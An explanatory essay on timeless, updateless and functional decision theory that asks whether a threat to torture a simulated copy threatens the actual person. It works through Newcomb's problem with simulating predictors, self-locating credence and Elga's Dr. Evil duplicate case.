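# Threats against simulated copies in timeless decision theory, and whether they threaten the actual self

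## Decision theories, predictors and four reasons a simulated punishment might count

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlined in 2009 and published at length in 2010. An agent who follows TDT treats her decision as the result of a computation, much as 12 is the result of 3 times 4, and chooses as if she were determining that result wherever the computation runs. A computer that simulates her accurately enough will reach the same decision, and she takes this into account when she decides.

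Timeless decision theory raises a puzzle about threats. Suppose a stranger cannot touch a woman but can simulate her, and he will torture the simulation unless she does what he wants. Is he threatening her, or only something that resembles her? The answer depends partly on how an agent ought to choose, which decision theory addresses, and partly on who she is and what she cares about, which it leaves open.

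### Evidence, causes and computations

Decision theorists mostly agree on the general form of a rational choice. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number representing how much she wants it. For each available act, she multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability if she acts that way, then adds up the products. She picks the act with the highest sum. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret "if she acts that way".

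Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent regards her act as a piece of news and picks the act that would be the best news about how things are. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she counts only what her act physically brings about. The two come apart when somebody has forecast the choice in advance, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put money in a box or left it empty according to her forecast of what the chooser will do. (A predictor, in this literature, is any agent who forecasts another's choice reliably and acts on the forecast.)

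In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) starts explaining his theory with an example simpler than a predictor. One calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456. An observer who sees 56,088 on the Mars calculator knows what the Venus calculator shows before any signal could have travelled between the planets, because both are doing the same calculation and it has only one answer.

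A small change turns this into a choice. Asha is on Mars in front of a red button and a blue one. On Venus, a program that has no experiences carries out the same reasoning as Asha, step for step from the same premises. Pressing the red button pays her $1. Separately, she receives $100 if the program concludes "blue".

If Asha follows CDT, she reasons that her choice has no effect on what happens on Venus. If p is the probability that the program arrives at "blue", pressing red is worth 100p + 1 dollars and pressing blue is worth 100p, so she presses red. The program reasons the same way and arrives at "red", so she leaves with $1. If she follows EDT, she presses blue, because pressing blue is strong evidence that the program also arrives at "blue", and she compares $100 for blue with $1 for red. If she follows TDT, she also presses blue, because if the reasoning she shares with the program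 comes out "blue", both of them arrive at "blue" and she gets $100. Unlike EDT, this reasoning doesn't rely on her act as evidence about the program.

EDT and TDT agree here, so a different case is needed to separate them. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum helps protect against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of abstainers; among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. But because carriers do most of the chewing, chewers as a group die far more often. A simple EDT agent avoids gum because chewing would be evidence that she carries the gene. A CDT agent chews, and so does a TDT agent, because the gene may incline her to chew, but whether she has it does not depend on her reasoning. Defenders of EDT reply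 with the "tickle defence": an agent who notices her craving for gum already has the evidence that she carries the gene, so she may as well chew. Yudkowsky notes that Ellery Eells, who developed the defence, concluded that it would also make an EDT agent side with CDT in Newcomb's problem.

### A node for the answer

Yudkowsky builds TDT on causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A causal graph has a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow wherever one fact influences another. To work out what an act would cause, a CDT agent performs "surgery" on the graph. She cuts the arrows that lead into the node for her act, sets the node to the act she is considering, and recalculates everything downstream, leaving the other nodes unchanged.

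Such a graph fails for the two calculators. It has arrows from a factory to both machines, and from each machine to its screen. Suppose someone inspects both machines transistor by transistor and learns the full state of each. By the ordinary rules of causal graphs, any remaining uncertainty about one screen should then be independent of any uncertainty about the other, but the two are clearly still dependent.

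The 2010 paper illustrates the mistake with a numerical example. One calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune multiply 678 by 987, and the observer has been reliably told that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She gives each possibility 50 per cent on each screen. If the screens were independent, she would have to assign 25 per cent to Mongolia showing the first number and Neptune the second, and a ticket that paid $100 in that case would be worth $25 to her. Yudkowsky points out that she would not pay ten cents for it.

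The graph has no node for the product of 678 and 987, which is what the observer is unsure about. So Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the abstract computation, with an arrow to each screen. Evidence can travel up to this node as well as down from it. If three slightly unreliable calculators work on 123 times 456, two might show 56,088 and the third 56,086. An observer would sensibly conclude that the answer is probably 56,088 and that one machine made an error. For Yudkowsky, the node represents what the reasoner doesn't know about the implications of her own beliefs, not an object outside physics. A reasoner who saw every implication would not need it.

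TDT becomes a theory of choice by treating an agent's decision as the output of a computation too. The agent puts a node of the same kind above her own act, and when she considers her options, she intervenes on that node rather than on the one for her physical movement. Everything that depends on the computation's output then changes with it, including what Asha's finger does and what the program on Venus does.

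A computation here includes its inputs, so it has a single output. For example, 678 times 987 is a computation, but "multiply by three" is a procedure whose output depends on its input. A simulation of Asha that received different information would therefore be running a different computation, and might decide differently. However, Yudkowsky would still expect the same decision if the walls were green in Asha's room and blue in the simulated one, as long as she had no idea that the colour marked anything, because wall colour has no bearing on her reasons.

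### The formula

The formulas below give the three theories in slightly simplified notation. In each, the agent picks the act A with the highest sum.

```
EDT:   Σ  U(O) × P(O | A)
CDT:   Σ  U(O) × P(O | do(A))
TDT:   Σ  U(O) × P(C = A □→ O | R)
```

Σ sums over every possible outcome O, U(O) is the utility of that outcome, P is probability, and the vertical bar means "given". In the first line, P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent does A. In the second, do(A) means that the physical act is set to A by surgery. In the third, C is "this computation", the one evaluating the formula, and C = A means that it yields A. The boxed arrow □→ is a counterfactual, "if it were so, then". The agent sets the node C to A by surgery and looks at how probable O becomes. R is what Yudkowsky calls the "rest of universe", everything else she knows, which she holds as given.

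C can refer to itself because a program can contain an accurate description of itself without having worked out its own output. A harder problem is that a computation has only one possible output, so an agent who asks what would follow from the other answer is asking about something logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this, but the agent does not know which answer is impossible until she has decided.

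His one-sentence version of the theory tells an agent to choose as though she controlled the result of the abstract computation she implements, including "all other instantiations and simulations of that computation". The puzzle about threats comes from that last phrase, which includes simulations but doesn't specify whether they feel anything or are the same person as the agent.

### Choosing before the evidence comes in

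R contains the agent's observations. A TDT agent updates on these and then asks which output would be best. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed these problems with Yudkowsky online, proposed a theory without the updating step, later called updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent as a program S that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S, possibly at several points. The agent considers how the larger program would run if S returned Y on input X, including in branches of the world that X seems to rule out.

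His first example shows the difference. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent who takes the toss as given, as in TDT's formula, counts only the $100 loss and refuses. Dai's agent averages over both outcomes of the toss. If the forecast is accurate, paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, whereas refusing leaves it with $100 either way. So it pays, even though it knows the coin landed heads.

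Dai's first version of UDT chose the answer to one input at a time. In a revision from February 2010, which is what people now usually mean by UDT, the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule for every situation she may meet. She picks the policy that looks best before any observation and then carries it out. This matters a great deal for threats, because an agent who has just received one can still consider whether people who give in to such threats receive more of them.

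Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT). Their *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) keeps the idea that an agent chooses the output of her decision function, and uses the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between that output and everything that varies with it. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other in either way. FDT treats observations as UDT does. What the agent sees determines which node she operates on (the node for "my output, having seen this"), but she does not use it to rule out the worlds in which she would have seen something else. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version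 ranks policies. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented the theory in an academic journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and in the preprint they call it a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier one.

None of these theories has displaced the older two among philosophers. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people in the online rationality community take FDT very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not. *On Functional Decision Theory* traces the disagreement to how one measures rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares judge it by how well a pattern of behaviour works out for the agent, while a defender of CDT can reply that some situations reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody has a general method for working out which things depend subjunctively on which, and they call this perhaps the largest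 open problem for the theory. The answer is obvious for two identical calculators but not for a human being and a stranger's rough model of them, and much of the argument about simulated punishment assumes that the model is good enough.

### Trades and threats without contact

An acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, each of whom acts on a model of what the other would do. Suppose Asha and Boris live in different galaxies, too far apart for light ever to pass between them. Boris would like a monument to exist in Asha's galaxy, and Asha would like her favourite poems to exist in his. Making either one would reduce the maker's utility by 1 unit and increase the other's by 10. Asha works out that Boris will print the poems if and only if he works out that she will build the monument, and Boris reasons the same way about her. Both go ahead, and each ends up 9 units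 better off. A CDT agent in Asha's place would not build the monument, because building it would not cause Boris to print the poems.

It is a strong assumption that each can model the other so well. It is easiest to accept when the two reason identically, as in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The FDT agent cooperates because she reasons that her twin will reach the same decision she does.

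An acausal threat works only because its target models the threatener, with no message or causal contact between them. Suppose Boris wants his monument but doesn't want to print poems. He resolves instead to burn every copy of the poems already in his galaxy if Asha is not going to build the monument. He does not and cannot tell her this. Asha can discover the threat only by working out what someone like Boris would do, and he could not have influenced her if she had never thought about him. Most blackmail in the literature is more ordinary. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples, the victim still receives a letter even though the blackmailer predicts her victim perfectly.

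In another version of the case, Boris threatens a simulation of Asha instead of the poems. The simulation is a running computation that reproduces her reasoning and, we assume, her experience. Boris will torture it if it decides against the monument.

### Four reasons to mind

Asha may have reason to care because she might be the simulation. If Boris has copied her circumstances along with her mind, she cannot tell from her experience whether she is the woman in her own galaxy or the computation in his. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. A person can know every fact about the world and still not know which of several indistinguishable individuals they are. The torture might then happen to Asha herself, and she can fear it as she fears any other uncertain danger, though how probable she should think it is a separate question. This reason does not apply if she can tell the two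 situations apart, for instance because she knows that Boris will make his copy only long after she has decided.

Asha may instead be sure that she is the original but believe that the simulation is the same person as her. On some views, a person is a pattern of mental organisation, and whatever continues the pattern is that person. Asha would then care about the simulation in the way people care about what will happen to them next week. This reason depends on a contested theory of personal identity. Self-locating uncertainty does not, because a person can be certain that there are two people and still wonder which one she is.

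Asha may also just care about the simulation, as she might about a sister or a stranger. For this reason to apply, the simulation must be able to suffer and Asha must mind its suffering, and people will differ on how much they mind. The simulation doesn't have to be her, and she doesn't have to doubt her own situation.

The remaining reason comes from TDT. The simulation runs the same computation as Asha, so her choice determines what it chooses and therefore whether Boris tortures it. This relation holds between any two things that compute the same function, including two pocket calculators that nobody cares about.

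That last point separates what an agent controls from what she values. The formula represents her control through P, the probability of an outcome if the computation yields A, and her values through U, which she supplies herself. Yudkowsky says the older theories disagree about probabilities and not at all about ends. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce to the same effect and extend the point to FDT.

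Suppose Asha has no doubt about which of the two she is, and counts the simulation as somebody else. Building the monument loses her 1 unit. The torture is 100 units bad for whoever undergoes it, and she gives another's suffering a weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose also that Boris has already made his threat, and ignore any loss to the simulation from building a monument itself. If Asha follows TDT, she counts building as a loss of 1 and refusing as a loss of 100w. With w at 0.05, refusing loses 5, so she builds. With w at 0, refusing loses nothing, so she refuses, even if her choice completely settles the simulation's fate. If she follows CDT, she refuses even with w at 0.05, because she thinks she can't influence the simulation's choice and would lose 1 unit for no effect. She has a reason to give in only if she thinks her choice controls what happens to the simulation and also cares about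 its suffering, and TDT supplies only the control.

The FDT agent cooperates with her twin because she herself will be better off, and the twin's million does not enter her reasoning. Dai's design explicitly separates what the agent cares about from how it chooses. The programmer first gives the agent a list of the programs it cares about and a utility function over how they run. The agent then works out what its output would change in them. If the program in which Boris tortures a simulation is missing from the list, or makes no difference to the utility function, the agent will disregard it.

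TDT is neutral on personal identity, even though Yudkowsky represents the decision-maker as an abstract process that also runs in the simulation. He mentions the question of whether an uploaded mind would be "really you" or "just a copy" only to set it aside as "wholly orthogonal" to his essay. He needs only the premise that one computation can have two physical instances. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise decline to say what sort of thing a computation is.

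An agent who doesn't care about her copies can still care a great deal about controlling what they do, if something she already wants depends on it. Asha on Mars didn't care about the program on Venus, but she took it into account when she chose, because whether she got $100 depended on what it did. A threat to hurt only the simulation puts nothing like that at risk. It can move a selfish Asha only if she thinks that the simulation is the same person as she is, or that she may be the simulation herself. The second thought would move her even if she followed CDT, because if she is the simulation, refusing would cause her own torture.

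## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the chooser

Decision theorists have mostly used cases about money, rather than torture, to explore the idea that one might be a simulation. They do this with Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

Asha faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor examined her earlier and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He can't change the contents now. Asha knows all this and knows his forecasts are nearly always right.

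| | He expected one box | He expected two |
|---|---|---|
| Asha takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Asha takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Asha follows CDT, she takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more in either column. Nozick imagined a friend who can see inside the opaque box but may not speak. The friend would want her to take both boxes whatever he saw.

If she follows EDT, she treats her choice as evidence about the forecast. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. She one-boxes as long as his accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. If she follows TDT, she also one-boxes, because she treats the forecast as depending on the same computation as her choice.

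### A chooser inside the forecast

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal says he would find the argument for taking both boxes convincing if the predictor's method needed no explanation. But he argues that any part of a person's memory can affect her decision, so to predict a hard choice almost without error, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate her deliberation. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it is organised and what it does, not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulation would also be conscious, and the chooser can't know whether she is the simulation.

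If Asha is the simulation, her choice comes before the predictor fills the opaque box, and it causes him to fill it or leave it empty. This is ordinary forward causation, so a follower of CDT has to count it. Neal adds that the friend's advice loses its force. The friend may not exist, because the predictor may have simulated Asha without him. If he does exist and understands the situation, he will tell her to take one box. Neal had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it.

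The computer scientist Scott Aaronson independently reached the same conclusion in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. His chooser remembers a summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, an odd number, and settles on one box. Since she could base her choice on anything in her memory, Aaronson calls the task of predicting it "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably can predict everything else about her too. He concludes that the predictor must be running a copy of her. She can't tell whether she is the copy by pinching herself, because the copy pinches itself too.

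Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour, so for him the copy is Asha. The argument doesn't require this claim. Neal's reasoning also works for someone who thinks the simulation is a different person.

### How likely she has to think it

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, do the sum for a chooser with a credence (a degree of belief) of one half in being the simulation. If she is the simulation, one-boxing brings in $1,000,000 that two-boxing would not. If she is the real chooser, it forgoes $1,000. For CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

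```
0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500
```

If p is Asha's credence that she is the simulation, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever p × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − p) × $1,000, which means whenever p is above 1 in 1,001, far below one half. She can be 99.9 per cent sure that she isn't the simulation and still have a causal reason to one-box. A credence of one half rests on a disputed principle of indifference between situations one can't tell apart, but she could reject that principle and still have a credence well above the threshold.

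*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) considers an imperfect simulation that matches the real chooser with probability R. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is still $499,500, whatever R is. Under EDT, it is $999,000 × R, nearly twice as much when the simulation is good, because EDT also counts what one chooser's choice indicates about the other's.

### A predictor who is right three times in four

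Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time. He could achieve this by tossing a coin. On heads he fills the opaque box at random and is right half the time. On tails he simulates Asha, fills the box according to what the simulation chooses, and is always right. The real Asha is therefore the only chooser on heads, while on tails her simulation chooses too.

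Philosophers disagree about how likely Asha should think it is that she is the simulation. The question has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether somebody wakes once or twice, with no memory of the other waking. "Halfers" say that Asha would have found herself in front of the boxes however the coin fell, so she has learned nothing about the coin and her credence in tails should stay at 1/2. She then splits that half evenly between the two choosers who exist after tails, which gives a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation. "Thirders" weight each position by the expected number of choosers in it. The real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails and the simulation after tails each exist with probability 1/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

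With the usual sums, CDT favours one-boxing whether Asha's credence in being the simulation is 1/4 or 1/3, by $249,250 in the first case and about $332,667 in the second. But suppose the opaque prize is only $2,500. Before the experiment, Asha would plan to one-box, since one-boxing yields $1,875 on average and two-boxing yields $1,625. With the thirder's credence of 1/3, CDT agrees with that plan, favouring one-boxing by about $167, but with a credence of 1/4 it favours two-boxing by $125, so she takes both boxes.

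### Beliefs that make the best plan acceptable

Cooper and colleagues compare CDT with the policy that looks best in advance, when the agent takes into account everything that varies with her policy, to see whether suitable beliefs about where she is can always bring the two into line. They describe a problem by how the rest of the world responds as she changes her probability of choosing each act. With the 75 per cent predictor, if Asha one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. A predictor who simulates her half the time produces exactly this linear relationship.

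In one of their harder examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, under a drug that stops her from remembering the first time, and she counts as loyal only if she is loyal both times. If Dorothea stays loyal with probability p, Theodora does so on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave the same way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Two occasions make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder in Dorothea's place has a credence of 6/7 in being simulated. The simulations are a device for working out what Dorothea should believe, and Theodora need not actually run them.

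Cooper and colleagues drop the simulations when no fixed number of them can reproduce how something depends on the agent's policy. The agent instead assigns some credence to being each thing that responds to her policy. This credence is higher the more often the thing acts, with a weight that must fit how its behaviour changes when she changes hers slightly. Their main result is that, if the response is smooth (differentiable), CDT can accept every policy that is best in advance, given suitable beliefs of this kind. CDT accepts a policy if an agent who expects to follow it thinks no other act would cause a better outcome.

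This is weaker than it may sound, because CDT can also accept bad policies. Dorothea's best policy is to stay loyal with probability about 0.88. CDT accepts that policy, but it also accepts always testifying, and staying loyal with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy available to her. Cooper and colleagues are also openly looking for beliefs that justify good policies. Someone who thinks beliefs should depend only on evidence may not be satisfied with credences found in this way.

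It also matters whether the predictor's response changes smoothly with the chooser's probability of one-boxing. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects the chooser to randomise, so the response jumps: a chooser who is certain to one-box finds a million, while one who does so with probability 0.999 finds nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that, once jumps are possible, there is at least one problem where CDT cannot accept the single best policy under any reasonable rule for self-locating belief. A reasonable rule must meet two conditions. If an exact copy of the agent exists with some probability, she must give some credence to being that copy, and must think that acting in a certain way makes the copy likelier to do the same. She must also give no credence to being in a position that has no chance of arising. The theorem doesn't show that every jump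 causes trouble, but it does mean that an agent's uncertainty about her position cannot make CDT follow the best advance policy in every problem.

### Controlling the act, the prediction or both

In the simulation argument, Asha doesn't know whether she is the real chooser, who controls only which boxes leave the room, or the simulation, who controls only what goes into the opaque box. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with TDT and similar theories, in which the agent's choice determines both the act and the prediction. With a perfect predictor, a TDT agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and her credence that she is the simulation doesn't affect the comparison.

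The two approaches give different advice if the predictor uses a program that reproduces Asha's reasoning but has no experiences, like the program on Venus. Asha has experiences, so she can be sure she isn't the program. If she follows CDT, she no longer has a reason to one-box, so she takes both boxes. If she follows TDT, she still one-boxes.

Asha and her simulation can share a policy and still act differently, so it would be a mistake to merge the two arguments by saying that she and her simulation are one person making one choice. Neal gives the example of a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the choice most of them make. Suppose that every version of Asha takes one box with the same probability p, each using her own source of randomness. The real Asha does best on average when p is about 0.99983. Occasionally she takes both boxes while at least two of her simulations take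 one, and she leaves with $1,001,000. On average, she gains eight cents over always one-boxing. A CDT agent who thinks she has a 1 in 4 chance of being the real chooser picks the same p.

### What the simulated chooser wants

A simulated Asha never gets to spend the million. The predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she chooses. The argument for one-boxing therefore works only if she wants the real Asha to be rich.

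Neal acknowledged this in 2006. He supposed that the simulation sympathises with the real chooser, or that the chooser already meant to give the money to charity, in which case both versions want the same thing. Aaronson told a reader that the goal is, by assumption, to maximise the real chooser's earnings. In his 2026 paper, Neal works out what follows without this assumption. If Asha would stop caring about the real chooser's money once she learned that she was the simulation, she should decide as if she were real, because if she is simulated, nothing she does affects what she cares about. CDT then recommends taking both boxes again, however likely she thinks it is that she is simulated.

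The argument works again if the simulation cares even a little about the real Asha. Suppose Asha has a credence of one half that she is the simulation and, if she is, values each dollar the real Asha receives s times as much as she would value receiving it herself. One-boxing then has the higher expected value if s is greater than 1/1,000.

Neal doubts that having no sympathy is coherent. He thinks someone who cares only about herself, and not about people who closely resemble her, should be indifferent to her own future self, since who she is changes from minute to minute. But an egoist can reply that she will become her future self, whereas a simulation that the predictor is about to switch off will never become the real Asha. Whether this difference matters depends on one's theory of personal identity, so the argument about money needs either such a theory or some sympathy.

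A threat of punishment needs neither. Suppose Boris threatens his simulation of Asha on the same terms as before (1 unit for the monument, 100 for the torture), but Asha cares only about herself. If p is her credence in being the simulation, her expected loss is (1 − p) × 1 if she agrees to build and p × 100 if she refuses. When p is one half, these losses are 0.5 and 50. Under CDT, she should agree whenever p is above 1 in 101.

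The simulated Asha acts for somebody else in the calculation about money, but to protect herself in the one about torture. Neal also sets aside the possibility that there is no real chooser and no real money, though he thinks anyone who knew that a predictor could simulate her thoughts would take it very seriously. If there is no real Asha, a simulated one gains nothing for anyone by one-boxing, but Boris can torture his simulation even if no real Asha exists to build his monument.

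### Whether a prediction has to feel anything

The simulation argument also depends on the assumption that an accurate prediction requires a simulation with experiences. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the chooser takes, and that simulating a small part of her brain might be enough for that. Aaronson replied that she could base the choice on any memory or feeling she liked. Another reader doubted that people have enough computational power to do this. The first reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the chooser knew it and accepted it. The comment was partly a joke, but the weakness is real, because someone with a settled opinion about Newcomb's problem is easy to predict without simulating her childhood memories.

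Neal now treats moderate and nearly perfect accuracy differently. A predictor with enough data could sort people into categories by traits such as schooling and medical history, and predict that each person will choose as their category usually has. Neal argues that, even with today's technology, this could raise accuracy well past 50.05 per cent, the point where EDT and CDT start to disagree. Such a predictor creates no copy, so the chooser knows that she is the real one, and Neal thinks she should take both boxes.

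Neal thinks that a predictor could reach 99.99 per cent accuracy only by simulating the person and the room in detail, because some people's choices will depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. He isn't confident that such a simulation is possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain's physical state. He guesses that one could in principle make a conscious being quite similar to the chooser, but that for some people this being would often choose differently from the original. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, though Neal leaves open whether running the copy would create a second conscious being.

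If functionalism is false, even a detailed simulation might be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Neal says that someone who believes the simulation is a zombie knows she is not the simulation, and he would then treat the prediction like one based on categories.

Cooper and colleagues offer a reply on behalf of the simulation argument, which is that perhaps Asha should count herself as possibly being the prediction even if nobody simulates her. One justification is that whether she might be a given thing should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. On this view, if the prediction is certain to match her choice, she should treat it as she would an exact copy.

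The reply is reasonably good when only money is at stake, because nothing has to happen to the prediction. Asha wants dollars in the real world, and "I may be the prediction" is a way of giving weight to a prediction's effect on them. The credence itself depends partly on how it is calculated. In a second version of the twins' case, Cooper and colleagues calculate Dorothea's credence in being Theodora as 2/3 by one method and 5/6 by another. The method with the higher credence gives her choice a smaller effect when she is Theodora, and CDT accepts the same policies under both methods.

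This kind of calculation doesn't work for pain. Suppose that Boris predicts Asha's choice from a file on people like her, and that the file has no experiences. She may give a credence of 2/3 or 5/6 to being the entry that reads "refuses", but Boris can't torture an entry in a file. If she estimated the pain she might suffer as the entry, her fear would depend on how she calculated her credence, and no fact about the world would determine which method she should use. The theorem about CDT and the best advance policy doesn't cover an agent who minds the torture only if she is the one who undergoes it, because the theorem assumes that utility depends only on how the whole situation ends.

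The reply also fails under functionalism. A functionalist thinks that a system has experiences if it reproduces enough of a person's inner organisation, and an entry that matches Asha on a single decision reproduces almost none of hers. To make a selfish Asha fear for herself, Boris has to build something that feels and that can't tell, while it decides, whether it is the simulation or the real Asha. It doesn't have to predict her well, because in the monument calculation Asha weighs what will happen to her if she is the simulation and refuses, and that stays the same even if the real Asha would have agreed.

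## Elga's Dr. Evil, threatened through a duplicate

Asha should give in to Boris if her credence in being the simulation is above 1 in 101. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that the credence in a case like hers should be exactly one half. His case replaces the computer simulation with a duplicate, a second physical person in the same mental state as the first, so there is no doubt that the copy can feel pain.

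Dr. Evil is safe in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. In a letter, the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) tells him that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and he is reading the same letter. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes and takes the steps that would deactivate the real battlestation, the PDF will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

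The letter matters because it should make Elga's Dr. Evil less sure that he is Dr. Evil. If he is Dup and refuses, the PDF will torture him. He may never have cared what happens to duplicates, and the letter gives him no reason to start. He also doesn't have to regard Dup's pain as his own, because Dup is a different person, who has only just come into existence and remembers a childhood that somebody else lived. Someone who accepts pattern identity might disagree that Dup is a different person, but the argument doesn't rely on that view.

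Dr. Evil's memories of being Dr. Evil don't show that he isn't Dup, because Dup has the same memories. Elga compares him to O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car who knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock, forget it, and wake again at two. When O'Leary wakes at one, he can't infer the time from having no memory of an earlier waking, because he would have none at two either. Similarly, Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's past, but he can't infer from them that this past is his own.

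### Centred worlds and the principle of indifference

The letter leaves Dr. Evil with self-locating uncertainty. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this kind of uncertainty in 1979 with an example of two gods, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know everything there is to know about their world, but neither knows which god he is.

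Philosophers represent such beliefs with centred worlds. A possible world is a complete way for things to be. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time picked out, so it also specifies who one is and what time it is. Elga calls two centred worlds "similar" if they share a possible world and the individuals picked out are in states that feel exactly alike, including their apparent memories. His principle of indifference is that one should give similar centred worlds equal credence. Dr. Evil should therefore be as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil.

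The principle applies only to centred worlds within the same possible world. Someone could imagine being a brain in a vat, fed her current experiences by a computer. Elga thinks it would be absurd for her to give that possibility the same credence as ordinary life, because she can reasonably doubt that any such brain exists. But Dr. Evil accepts that both he and Dup exist, so he can't dismiss the possibility that he is Dup as far-fetched.

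### A coin and a coma

Elga argues for the principle with the case of a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and the next morning he and his duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Al knows the whole procedure in advance. To show that Al should then have a credence of one half in being Al, Elga adds a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it while Al sleeps and duplicate him however it lands. The toss doesn't affect the duplication, so it shouldn't affect Al's credence in being Al.

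When Al wakes, there are four possibilities: heads or tails, and he is Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences, where the vertical bar again means "given":

```
P(heads) = 10%
P(heads | I am Al) = 10%
P(heads | heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate) = 10%
```

Al knew the chance of heads before he slept and has learned nothing about the toss since, which supports the top line. The middle line holds because the researchers duplicate him in the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails, so he would learn nothing about the coin by finding out that he is Al.

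The bottom line is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with a variant called COMA. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but only one man wakes. On heads they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and on tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes can say, "Either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate." His credence in heads should therefore match the bottom line.

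Elga argues that Al's credence in heads should still be 10 per cent. Al knew before he slept that someone would wake in this state however the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin. If the man who wakes trusted his memories of being Al, he would be relieved and conclude that the coin had landed heads, but nine times out of ten he would be the duplicate.

"Tails and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al" (middle line), and so is "tails and I am the duplicate" (bottom line). The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since tails has a probability of 90 per cent, each gets 45 per cent. "Heads and I am Al" gets a ninth of that, 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and I am the duplicate".

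| | I am Al | I am the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |
| Total | 50% | 50% |

In an appendix, Elga extends the argument to people who are uncertain about other things as well, and to people who, like O'Leary, don't know what time it is.

### When Dr. Evil should surrender

Let T be how bad the torture would be for Dr. Evil, and L how much he would lose by giving up his plan. If he is Dr. Evil, he loses L by surrendering and nothing by refusing. If he is Dup, he loses nothing by surrendering, because his battlestation is a replica, and he loses T by refusing. With a credence of one half in each, his expected loss is 0.5 × L if he surrenders and 0.5 × T if he refuses, so he should surrender if the torture would be worse for him than losing his plan.

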